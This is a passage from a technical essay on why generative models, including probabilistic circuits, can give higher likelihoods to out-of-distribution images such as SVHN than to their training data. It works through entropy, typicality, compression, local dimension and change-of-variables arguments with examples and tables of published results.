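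The entropy formula gives the same answer. Per value, H(p) is 1.419 nats, H(q) is 0.726 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.318. H(q) and KL(q ‖ p) add up to 1.044 nats, which is 0.375 less than H(p).

Foreign inputs could have a higher average log-likelihood than familiar ones even if the two distributions overlapped heavily. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem address this with Chebyshev's inequality. If the foreign input's log-likelihood minus the familiar input's has a positive mean μ and variance σ², the foreign input receives the higher likelihood with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². Here μ is 1,152 and σ² is 1,632, so the probability is at least 99.8%. The probability rises with the number of dimensions, and with one value per input instead of 3,072 it would be only about 70%.

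If the roles are swapped, so that the model has variance 0.25 and the foreign inputs have variance 1, the foreign inputs score 1.5 nats per value lower than the training data, or 4,608 nats in total, and the detector works almost perfectly. Two Gaussians are therefore enough to reproduce the one-way pattern in the table.

This p is also a probabilistic circuit, with one product node and 3,072 Gaussian leaves, and it computes its likelihood exactly. It also matches the familiar distribution exactly, which no trained model does, so the first premise of the threshold rule holds but the second fails. Exact inference can't prevent this failure, because the failure doesn't come from an error in the likelihood.

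The same thing happens with probabilities instead of densities. If a circuit models 784 black-or-white pixels, each independently white with probability 0.2, images drawn from it have an average log-likelihood of −392 nats, but the all-black image has a log-likelihood of −175 nats.

Measurements on real images support this. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the average image. If two datasets have the same average image, the approximation depends only on their variances. The variances in the red, green and blue channels were 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10 and confirmed that moving pixels towards mid-grey raises the likelihood of images from both datasets.

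This approximation is crude for a flow, as the paper acknowledges, but exact for a product of Gaussian leaves. Suppose we fit such a circuit to CIFAR-10 with one variance per colour channel. If the two datasets had equal means, their measured variances would give SVHN an average log-likelihood advantage of 267 nats over CIFAR-10. Any difference in the means would reduce this advantage, and a circuit with sum nodes could behave differently.

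### Which premise fails for real images

In the Gaussian example, half-contrast noise is extremely rare under p but still possible, and the same may not be true of house numbers under CIFAR-10's true distribution. If that distribution contains no house numbers, a perfect model would give them a density of zero. KL(q ‖ p) would then be infinite, and no entropy difference could make up for it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this and conclude that poor model fit may be part of the problem. For real images, then, the first premise, the second or both could be false. It is hard to settle which, because nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 at a picture of a house number.

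More careful training would not necessarily help. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density that has the same value on every training image and is arbitrarily high on a chosen finite set of foreign images. The construction takes probability from regions away from the training images and concentrates it in tiny balls around the foreign ones. Both densities give the training set the same likelihood, so which of them training finds depends on the design of the model.

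Models trained on photographs assign high densities to images of house numbers, yet never seem to generate them. Kamkari and colleagues explain this by distinguishing density from probability, which is density multiplied by volume. A model can assign a region very high density and still almost never sample from it if the region's volume is small enough.

Their illustration is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, which is again a small circuit, with one sum node over two products. The familiar component is wide in two directions and very thin in the third, while the foreign component is wide in one direction and very thin in the other two. Suppose the wide standard deviations are 1, the thin ones are 10⁻⁷, and the foreign component has weight 10⁻⁶. The density at the centre of the foreign component is then ten times the density at the centre of the familiar one, although only one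 sample in a million comes from the foreign component.

Kamkari and colleagues use the trained model to estimate the number of directions in which the density spreads out around an input, and flag the input if either this number or the likelihood is low. For their flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936. When the datasets were swapped, the AUROC stayed at 0.987.

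A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST also gave lower likelihoods to its own generated images than to MNIST digits. Those generated images follow the model's distribution by definition, so a poor fit to the clothing images can't fully explain the result. The model could still assign too much likelihood to the digits.

### What the models learn from neighbouring pixels

Neither account explains why a model trained on photographs gives house numbers a reasonable density at all. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the answer in the internal workings of the normalizing flow.

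RealNVP and Glow are built from coupling layers. Each layer splits the pixel values into two groups, such as the black and white squares of a checkerboard, and a neural network uses one group to shift and stretch the other. Stretching raises the likelihood through the correction term, but it also pushes values into the tails of the final bell curve unless the shift has first brought them close to zero. The layer therefore raises the likelihood most when the network can predict the second group accurately and subtract its prediction.

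With a checkerboard mask, a pixel's neighbours are its best predictors. A network trained on clothing also predicts the pixels of handwritten digits well, because a pixel surrounded by black is usually black in either dataset. The stretching was greatest in backgrounds and other large patches of one colour. SVHN images have many such patches, which would explain their high likelihood.

Hiding neighbouring pixels did not solve the problem. A flow trained on clothing still reconstructed halves of MNIST digits almost perfectly when each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other. The second layer could reconstruct the top half of an unfamiliar digit only because the first layer had encoded information about it in the bottom half.

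Kirichenko and colleagues then added a narrow layer to the networks, which makes both tricks harder. With only 10 or 50 units in that layer, the flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave much higher likelihoods to clothing than to digits. The same change helped the flow trained on CelebA, but it still gave slightly higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA.

The flows were capable of telling datasets apart, since they separated CIFAR-10 and SVHN cleanly when the training objective rewarded high likelihood on the first and low likelihood on the second. But CelebA, which was not included in the objective, still got likelihoods similar to CIFAR-10's. So training a flow to assign low likelihood to one kind of foreign image does not ensure that it will do the same for another.

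Circuits have no coupling layers, so the details of this explanation don't apply to them, but the role of neighbouring pixels may. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues found that neighbouring pixels play this role in autoregressive models too. They trained two models on CIFAR-10, an ordinary PixelCNN and a restricted version that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. The restricted model can't represent a dog or a truck, and its samples have consistent textures but no recognisable content.

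| Test images | Full model, bits per dimension | Local model, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The structure the full model learned beyond the local window improved likelihood by 0.13 bits on CIFAR-10 and not at all on SVHN. This difference helps a detector, since knowledge of larger structures raises the likelihood of only the familiar images. But SVHN's advantage under the full model is 0.99 bits, more than seven times as large. The likelihood does depend on what the picture shows, but texture has a much larger effect.

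### Simple images and compressed size

If smooth patches raise the likelihood, simpler images should score higher whatever they show. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested this on a dozen datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Flat-colour images had the highest likelihoods, followed by three greyscale datasets with large black backgrounds. Pure noise had the lowest likelihoods, and traffic signs had the second lowest.

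Serrà and colleagues measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression, for example as a PNG. This kind of compressor exploits repetition and smoothness and doesn't use any information about what the image depicts. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and stronger than −0.75 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Extremes such as blank images and noise probably make the correlation look tighter than it would be among ordinary photographs. Even so, Serrà and colleagues could still say that compressed size alone would detect OOD inputs about as well, or as badly, as the likelihood.

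In a controlled experiment, Serrà and colleagues also took images of random noise, averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, and enlarged the result to the original size. The log-likelihood rose at each step, which they attribute to falling complexity. But averaging noise also pulls every block towards mid-grey, and Nalisnick and colleagues had already shown that greying raises the likelihood, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

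Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

The score amounts to a likelihood ratio between the trained model and a general-purpose compressor. An input scores high, and counts as OOD, if the model needs more bits for it than its compressed size would suggest. Using the score raised Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950.

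Two problems weaken the case for the correction. Serrà and colleagues compared foreign images with the CIFAR-10 training images rather than held-out ones. With Glow, held-out CIFAR-10 images got an AUROC of 0.618 against the training images instead of the expected 0.5, so some of the apparent detection comes from the model's closer fit to its training images. The correction can also make detection worse when there was no inversion to correct. When Kamkari and colleagues applied it to a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.771.

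### Raising the entropy with noise

Kim and Yoon's 2026 method starts from the entropy formula. If foreign images receive higher likelihoods than the training data because their entropy is low, raising their entropy should bring their likelihoods below those of the training data. They first tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only, which a real detector could not do because it would not know which images were foreign. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC rose from near zero to almost one once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01. That is less than three of 256 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice.

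They also prove a lower bound on the average advantage of familiar inputs after the noise. With noise of variance σ² on d pixel values, it is

(d/2) log(e^{2H(q)/d} + 2πeσ²) − H(p*) − KL(p* ‖ p),

where p* is the familiar distribution. The bound grows with σ, as the entropy account suggests. But noise also changes KL(q ‖ p), which the bound leaves out because nobody can control it. A flow trained on clean photographs may give noisy images a low density simply because they are noisy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

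A real detector can't add noise only to foreign images, since it doesn't know which ones they are. Kim and Yoon's answer, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), has three steps:

1. Compute features of the input with ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and find the largest cosine similarity λ to the features of any training image.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), so that unfamiliar-looking inputs get more noise.
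3. Compute the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image, and flag the input if it is low.

For example, an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.16. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SPEM raised the AUROC of the residual flow from 0.026 to 0.992. The AUROC stayed above 0.999 with the datasets swapped, so SPEM avoids the main weakness of the compression score.

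The likelihood may contribute little to this success. Kim and Yoon tested a version that gives the flow only the noise, without the image, and its AUROC was 0.994. The similarity λ alone, without the flow, scored 0.995 and did at least as well as SPEM on nine of their ten dataset pairs. More noise lowers the likelihood, so in the noise-only version the flow just converts λ into another number that ranks the inputs in nearly the same order.

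Kim and Yoon argue that SPEM can beat similarity alone when the similarity is less reliable, though they do not claim that it does so on these benchmarks. To support their argument, they drew artificial values of λ that scored only about 0.76 on their own. With these values, SPEM reached 0.82 for a residual flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. However, the flow's plain likelihood had already scored 0.997 on that pair, so the added noise made a nearly perfect detector much worse.

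SPEM is better evidence about what drives a flow's likelihood than about how to repair it, because the information that separates the datasets comes from a classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Circuits trained on natural images

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a circuit on CIFAR-10, or on similarly varied photographs, and compares its likelihoods for those photographs with its likelihoods for simpler images such as SVHN. Bhumika K and colleagues wrote in 2026 that OOD detection with circuits had received comparatively little attention. Their tests of the root likelihood used tabular data and black-and-white MNIST digits, treating one class as in-distribution and the others as foreign.

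The best-known experiment with colour images trains on the less varied dataset. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (2023), Ventola and colleagues trained circuits on SVHN and tested them on CIFAR-100, LSUN and CINIC, another collection of small photographs. All three are more varied than SVHN's house numbers, so the entropy account predicts no inversion, and flows trained on SVHN show none against CIFAR-10. The experiment is therefore not a test of likelihood inversion.

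The evidence for inversion in circuits is a calculation, which proves that a circuit can rank foreign data higher even with exact inference and a perfect fit. It doesn't prove that a large trained circuit will do so on a particular pair of datasets. It probably would on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since flows, autoregressive models, VAEs and a diffusion model all do. The size of the effect is harder to predict. Shao and Liu's circuits captured less than half of the dependence between parts of an image, and a circuit that predicts pixels poorly from their neighbours would give SVHN less of a likelihood boost for its smooth patches. SVHN's lower contrast would still raise its likelihood.

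## High density and typical inputs are different things

The likelihood threshold rule assumes that in-distribution inputs have high density. Their density is usually higher than that of most other points, but it can be far below the model's maximum. Out-of-distribution inputs can therefore have higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones, and a rule that flags only low likelihoods accepts any that do.

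### A circuit over 1,000 pixels

Take a circuit with a single product node over 1,000 leaves, each of which makes its pixel white with probability 0.1. An image with k white pixels has log-likelihood

log p(x) = k log 0.1 + (1,000 − k) log 0.9 = −105.4 − 2.197k.

Each white pixel lowers an image's log-likelihood by about 2.2 nats, so the most probable image is the all-black one, with a log-likelihood of −105.4. Images drawn from the circuit have 100 white pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Their log-likelihoods average −325.1, with a standard deviation of 20.8, so the all-black image is about 10.5 standard deviations above the average. A hundred million draws would probably not include an image with fewer than 50 white pixels, let alone the all-black image.

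The all-black image is about 10⁹⁵ times as probable as any particular image with exactly 100 white pixels. But there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ such images, and their total probability is 4.2%, compared with about 10⁻⁴⁶ for the all-black image.

A cutoff of −359 flags the least likely 5% of the circuit's own images, which are those with more than 115 white pixels. It would catch random noise, since an image whose pixels are set by fair coin tosses scores about −1,204. But it would accept the all-black image, so the detector would never raise an alarm if a camera failed and sent only black frames.

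### The typical set

Information theory has a name for the region where the samples do fall. The typical set contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy, which is its average over samples. The circuit's entropy is 0.325 nats per pixel, so an image is typical, within a tolerance ε, if

|−log p(x)/1,000 − 0.325| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.05, the typical set consists of the images with 78 to 122 white pixels. It contains about 98% of the probability but only about 10¹⁶⁰ of the 10³⁰¹ possible images. The all-black image, at 0.105 nats per pixel, is outside the set.

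The typical set of a Gaussian is a thin shell around the mean. Samples from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions lie about √d from the mean. With 3,072 pixel values, that distance is about 55 and varies between samples by only about 0.7. If the mean is a uniform grey image, that image has the highest density, but no sample will look like it.

These examples rely on the pixels being independent, so that 1,000 pixels behave like 1,000 separate draws, but pixels in real images depend on one another. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that the known concentration results don't cover general distributions such as those of natural images.

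Trained image models nevertheless show a similar gap. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered the sampling of diffusion models towards high density. This produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the steering began. Almost all of these had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling never produced such images in practice.

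### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition of the typical set into a test in 2019, and it has since served as a baseline for circuits too. For a batch of M inputs, the typicality test computes the average negative log-likelihood and compares it with the model's entropy H. It flags the batch if

|−(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H| > ε,

so a batch can fail by being too likely as well as by being too unlikely.

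Most deep models have no formula for H, so the test uses the average negative log-likelihood of the training images as an estimate. The tolerance ε is the 99th percentile of the deviations from H across 50 batches of size M, drawn with replacement from 5,000 held-out familiar images. With only 50 batches, this percentile is close to the largest deviation, so ε is a rather noisy estimate. A perfectly set tolerance would give a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the rates in the experiments ranged from 0% to 5%.

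With the 1,000-pixel circuit, the test can detect foreign images more reliably in batches than one at a time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tolerance for a single image is about 54 nats. If foreign images have white pixels with probability 0.08 instead of 0.1, their log-likelihoods are 44 nats higher on average, and the test flags about 30% of them. For batches of ten, the tolerance shrinks to 17 nats, and the test flags nearly every foreign batch.

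The detection rates in the table follow this pattern on real images, with some striking exceptions. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces, in the same format as MNIST.

| Model and training data | Foreign data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
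| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test detects the best-known inversion, SVHN images given to a model trained on CIFAR-10, in every batch of ten. This is mostly because it flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, rather than because of the resampling. An ordinary two-sided t-test on the log-likelihoods, without resampling, also detected all of the SVHN batches of ten, and 44% of the batches of two.

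The PixelCNN gave letters almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothing, so larger batches did not help. The VAE separated the same two datasets almost perfectly in batches of two. Glow trained on CelebA did even worse than the PixelCNN when CIFAR-10 was the foreign data. The average likelihood of the CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of held-out faces, so no tolerance could flag the CIFAR-10 images and accept the faces.

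For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of similar small photographs, the test flagged only about 20% of batches even at M = 150. The two datasets probably have very similar low-level statistics because, as Wang and colleagues note, both come from the same larger collection. Nalisnick and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, which is incorrect because the datasets have different classes.

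### Single images

None of these results is for a single image, which is what a classifier usually has to accept or reject. Wang and colleagues tested that case by scoring each image by how far its log-likelihood was from the median for familiar images. They used PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and an ordinary multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | Foreign data | PixelCNN++, low only | PixelCNN++, two-sided | Gaussian, low only | Gaussian, two-sided |
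|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The two-sided score removes the inversions, but an AUROC of 0.69 is still too low for a reliable detector. The score also lowers AUROC where there was no inversion, as when CelebA is the out-of-distribution set for CIFAR-10. For PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, flagging only high likelihoods would have given 0.84, about 0.15 higher, but this requires knowing the right direction in advance.

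The Gaussian columns are useful evidence about circuits because a multivariate Gaussian is a circuit with one very large leaf. When fitted to CIFAR-10, it assigns higher density to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images almost every time. The inversion on real images can therefore occur without a neural network, although a Gaussian is a far cruder model than a trained circuit with many sum nodes.

### What the log-likelihood leaves out

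Suppose an image's first 100 pixels are white and the remaining 900 are black. Its log-likelihood under the 1,000-pixel circuit is −325.1, exactly the average, so the typicality test gives it a deviation of zero and accepts it more readily than almost any real sample.

The image looks odd to a person, and statistics other than likelihood would also reveal this. A sample has about ten white pixels among its first hundred, with a standard deviation of three, so this image's count is 30 standard deviations above the mean. As *StressDream* (2026) notes in a discussion of Gaussian noise, a typical sample has many statistics that are all near their expected values, and likelihood is only one of them.

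A larger batch would not help either. Suppose we draw images from the circuit and rearrange each one so that its white pixels come first. No rearranged image looks like a sample, but each has the same log-likelihood as the original, so the two sets have the same distribution of log-likelihoods. Any one-sided or two-sided threshold on the log-likelihood therefore flags both sets at the same rate.

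This is a case of a more general result in Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They prove that, under mild conditions, any test based on a single number computed from an input does no better than chance on some foreign distributions. Choosing a test is therefore always partly a guess about what foreign data will look like.

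Foreign data can match the average in less contrived ways. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that typicality accounts for the entropy of the training data but not of the incoming data. Foreign inputs may be both less varied than the training data and far from it, and these two effects on the likelihood can cancel.

For instance, suppose the half-contrast noise in the example of 3,072 Gaussian pixels is also brighter, with a mean of 0.866 instead of 0. Its average log-likelihood then falls to that of the familiar data. Its log-likelihoods are also less spread out than those of the familiar data, so the test would flag the noise less often than it flags familiar inputs.

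Wang and colleagues tried to use some of the missing information by predicting each pixel value from the earlier ones and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. For familiar images, the errors should be uncorrelated. With the Gaussian model, this test raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 0.95. But for CIFAR-10 against the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with it, the test reached only 0.60.

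### The case for estimation error

Typicality was supposed to explain the inversions as well as detect them. On that account, house numbers lie in a region of the CIFAR-10 distribution with high density but low total probability, so the model's high likelihoods for them are correct. Zhang and colleagues reject this. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many draws, so the true density of house numbers is zero and the high likelihoods are errors in the model.

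Their example shows how small such an error can be. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally probable, and 10,000 foreign ones with probability zero. A model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the foreign ones. Each familiar image now has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each foreign one 10⁻⁶, so the foreign images rank higher. The average log-likelihood of familiar images has fallen by only 0.01 nats. With 100 foreign images instead of 10,000, a fall of 0.0001 nats is enough.

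The same reasoning applies to the very large inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The divergence between SVHN and the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 is at least about 700 nats per image. If house numbers are spread fairly evenly over some region, the model gives that whole region a probability of roughly e⁻⁷⁰⁰ or less. Removing so little probability would not measurably change the likelihood of held-out photographs. The probability is also too small for anyone to ever see the model generate a house number.

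So estimation error is certainly a possible explanation. The arguments that typicality is an implausible one are less convincing.

If foreign inputs are possible under the familiar distribution, no test can be free of errors, but the errors can be negligible. In the example of 3,072 Gaussian pixels, noise at half the contrast is possible under the model. Even so, the sum of the squared pixel values is about 3,072 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of 78, and about 768 for foreign ones, with a standard deviation of 20. A test based on this sum would practically never be wrong.

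Zhang and colleagues also show that when the distributions overlap, a wrong model can detect foreign data better than a perfect one. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 images drawn from it. The second model fitted worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected CelebA images better (AUROC 0.98 against 0.96). Better density models are therefore not always better detectors, but this doesn't make overlap implausible, since even a perfect density can rank inputs badly.

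Their objection to the typical set itself is stronger. For the 1,000-pixel circuit, we could replace one image with 100 white pixels in the typical set with the all-black image. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, so the typical set's small size and high probability can't be the reason for calling the all-black image foreign. The better reason is that we can think of something that produces black frames, such as a broken camera, but nothing that produces that particular pattern of 100 white pixels. This reason depends on an assumption about foreign data, which typicality was meant to avoid.

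Wang and colleagues offer evidence that a high likelihood for outliers can be correct. They used a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, so that they could compute a lower bound on the true log-likelihood. To make outliers, they set half of the VAE's code to zero, which should move images towards the dense centre. A PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 of the VAE's images gave the outliers higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, in agreement with the true model. An energy-based model, a type that often ranks SVHN below CIFAR-10, separated the outliers from ordinary samples much less than the true model did. But Wang and colleagues built these outliers inside the VAE's distribution, so the result can't show whether SVHN's house numbers lie inside the distribution of CIFAR-10.

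Kamkari and colleagues cite the low likelihoods of a model's own samples as evidence against poor fit, but one of their comparisons is also evidence that their flow fits MNIST badly. The flow, trained on MNIST, distinguishes clothing from real digits perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When they replaced the real digits with the flow's own samples, the AUROC fell to 0.007. If the flow matched MNIST, real and generated digits would have the same likelihoods, and the two AUROCs would be equal.

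One result from the typicality experiments suggests the same thing. In theory, the test should use the model's entropy, which can be estimated from the model's samples. When Nalisnick and colleagues did this for Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the detection rate for NotMNIST in batches of 25 fell from 100% to 0%. The version that works measures the distance from the training data's average likelihood. Zhang and colleagues expect this version to help for a different reason, which is that foreign images will lie far from that average if a model wrongly gives them very high likelihoods.

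Estimation error looks like the better explanation for pairs as different as photographs and house numbers, though it depends on an assumption about the true distribution that its proponents admit is untestable. This explanation doesn't help users of circuits much, because a circuit with Gaussian leaves gives every image a positive density. It can't give out-of-distribution images the zero density that would make the threshold rule work perfectly, so users would have to rely on training to make their density low enough.

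### Local dimension and the paired test

Kamkari and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that draws on both positions. They agree that photographs and images of house numbers probably don't overlap, but they attribute the high densities to the tiny volume of the region that the out-of-distribution images occupy.

They gauge that volume by the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which one can move from an input and stay within the data. A point on a circle drawn on a page has local dimension one, although the page has two dimensions. The only way to change a flat-colour image and keep it flat is to change its red, green and blue levels, so its local dimension within the set of flat images is three. A photograph can vary in many more ways, so its local dimension is higher.

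Fewer directions mean less volume. In their mixture of two Gaussians, losing one wide direction shrinks the volume by a factor of ten million. This also explains why the inversion happens only one way. If the foreign images had a higher local dimension than the familiar ones, high density would come with a large volume, so the model would give them substantial probability and generate them.

Local dimension also determines how quickly the probability inside a small ball around an input grows with the ball's radius. Doubling the radius doubles the probability if the nearby data lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a surface.

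To estimate the local dimension from a flow, Kamkari and colleagues nudge an image's code in each direction and count the directions in which the image moves by more than a small cutoff τ. They choose τ so that the average count on 80 training images matches an estimate from the images' nearest neighbours. With τ fixed at 10⁻¹⁰ instead, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.936 to 0.730.

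The paired test accepts an input only if its likelihood and its local dimension are both high enough. These are the AUROCs for the flows:

| Trained on | Foreign data | Likelihood alone | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) | 0.394 | 0.596 |
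| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 |

The test repairs the severe inversions but does little for the closer dataset pairs. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because a test with two thresholds can reach many detection rates at each false-alarm rate, and the authors use the best one. An operator without foreign examples would not know which thresholds achieve it. The paired test also can't score below the likelihood alone on this measure, because one of the available settings ignores the local dimension. Its unchanged score of 0.987 for a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence that the second threshold is harmless in use.

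The method currently works only for flows and diffusion models. A circuit could measure the probability around an input more directly. To handle a missing pixel, a circuit sets that pixel's leaf to 1, the leaf's total probability. If it instead sets every leaf to its probability over a short interval around the observed value, one pass gives the exact probability of a small box around the image. Comparing two box sizes would show how quickly the probability grows. An experiment would have to test whether this separates real datasets, using a circuit that learns its variances. If every variance is fixed at 1, as in the 2018 circuits, the distribution is not thin in any direction and the growth rate is nearly the same around every image.

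## Why the score depends on coordinates and on the alternative

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a likelihood threshold could fail even if the model's density equalled the data's density everywhere. They argue that this could happen even with a single variable, because a density depends on the scale used to record the inputs.

For example, let X be a waiting time that follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, so its density is e⁻ˣ. One person records X and another records log X. Anyone can compute either number from the other, so the two records contain the same information. But their densities rank a very short wait and a long one differently:

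| | x = 0.01 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Density of X | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Density of log X | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The logarithm spreads short waits out and squeezes long ones together. It stretches the scale by a factor of 100 near x = 0.01, which divides the density there by 100, and shrinks the scale to a third near x = 3, which triples the density there.

If both people set their thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate, the first flags every wait above 2.996, which includes 3. The second flags waits below about 0.042 or above about 4.8, which includes 0.01 but not 3. They disagree about both inputs even though both use the exact density.

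### The argument and how far it goes

Le Lan and Dinh's general argument has four steps:

1. Whether something is an anomaly depends on the thing itself, such as the photographed object, and not on the numbers that record it.
2. A continuous, invertible change of variables f keeps all the information in those numbers.
3. So, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should reach the same verdict on f(x) as on x.
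4. A density threshold doesn't, because the density of f(x) is p(x) divided by the factor by which f stretches the space around x.

The third step relies on an analogy with classification. A perfect classifier for x is easy to turn into one for f(x) by inverting f first.

A change of variables can give a density almost any shape. Replacing each wait by its percentile makes the density 1 everywhere, so all inputs get the same score and the typicality test accepts all of them. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that changing one coordinate is enough to produce nearly any ranking of the inputs. If s(x) is the desired score, the new last coordinate is the integral of p/s along the old one. This stretches space by a factor of p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s.

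Fixing the final distribution doesn't prevent this. For any two points in a space of two or more dimensions, some invertible map swaps their densities while leaving the whole distribution unchanged. Knowing that a flow turns images into a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to determine which images are anomalous.

The average log-likelihood of foreign data is −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p), where q is the density of the foreign data and p is the model's density. A change of variables rescales p and q by the same factor at each point, which leaves the divergence unchanged, so the average depends on the coordinates only through the entropy H(q).

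### Coordinates as prior knowledge

The third step is the weak one. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rejected the paper mainly because they did not accept this step, according to a post by appliedAI TransferLab, a group that reviews machine-learning research for practitioners. The paper later appeared in the journal *Entropy*.

The post sides with the reviewers and gives a counterexample. Scientists know that particle states are uniform between 0 and 1, except in one of n equal intervals, where the density is half as high. They want to find that interval. Their instrument can only compare two particles, so for each particle they record the share of others with a lower state. These shares are uniform wherever the interval lies, so no amount of this data will reveal it. A detector that followed the third step would have to give the same answer for the raw states as for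 the shares, so it would miss the interval even in the raw states, where a histogram would show it.

This is a good reason not to demand invariance from every detector. But the histogram works only because the scientists already know that the anomaly is a dip in density on the original scale. Comparable knowledge about pixel values is hard to identify.

Image files, for instance, usually store brightness on a curved scale, and raising a stored value (as a fraction of the maximum) to the power 2.2 roughly recovers the light intensity. If one image has 3,072 values of 0.1 and another has 3,072 values of 0.5, converting both to light intensities raises the log-density of the darker image, relative to the brighter one, by 1.93 nats per value, or about 5,900 nats in total. That is more than twice SVHN's advantage over CIFAR-10 under Glow. Real datasets differ less in brightness than these two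 images, but neither scale is obviously the right one for OOD detection.

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the inversions to estimation error, reply that if foreign inputs have a true density of zero, they have zero density in every coordinate system, so no change of variables can rank them above familiar ones. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset makes the density positive everywhere. Both points seem right, but the first does not apply to a circuit with Gaussian leaves, because such a circuit never assigns zero density.

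### Discrete circuits and the choice of bins

A circuit over discrete values assigns probabilities rather than densities, so changing coordinates as in the exponential example introduces no stretching factor and leaves the score unchanged. If we rename the 256 brightness levels in any order and relabel the leaves to match, every image keeps the same probability.

The choice of bins can change which values are more probable. Suppose someone rounds waiting times into bins of width 0.02. The bin around 0.01 has probability 0.020 and the bin around 3 has probability 0.001. If each bin instead covers a range in which the longest wait is 1.1 times the shortest, the probabilities are about 0.001 and 0.014, so the order reverses. Converting greyscale digits to black and white is a choice of the same kind, as is merging categories in a table. Le Lan and Dinh give the example of text, where the probability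 of a sentence depends on how the software splits it into tokens.

Their example with coloured pixels shows how bins can hide an anomaly. Nearly all the pixels are spread over a cube of 1,000 shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would notice the white pixels. But these all share one colour, so white is about as probable as any single shade of black, and a likelihood threshold can single out only the dark grey.

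### The best test against a known alternative

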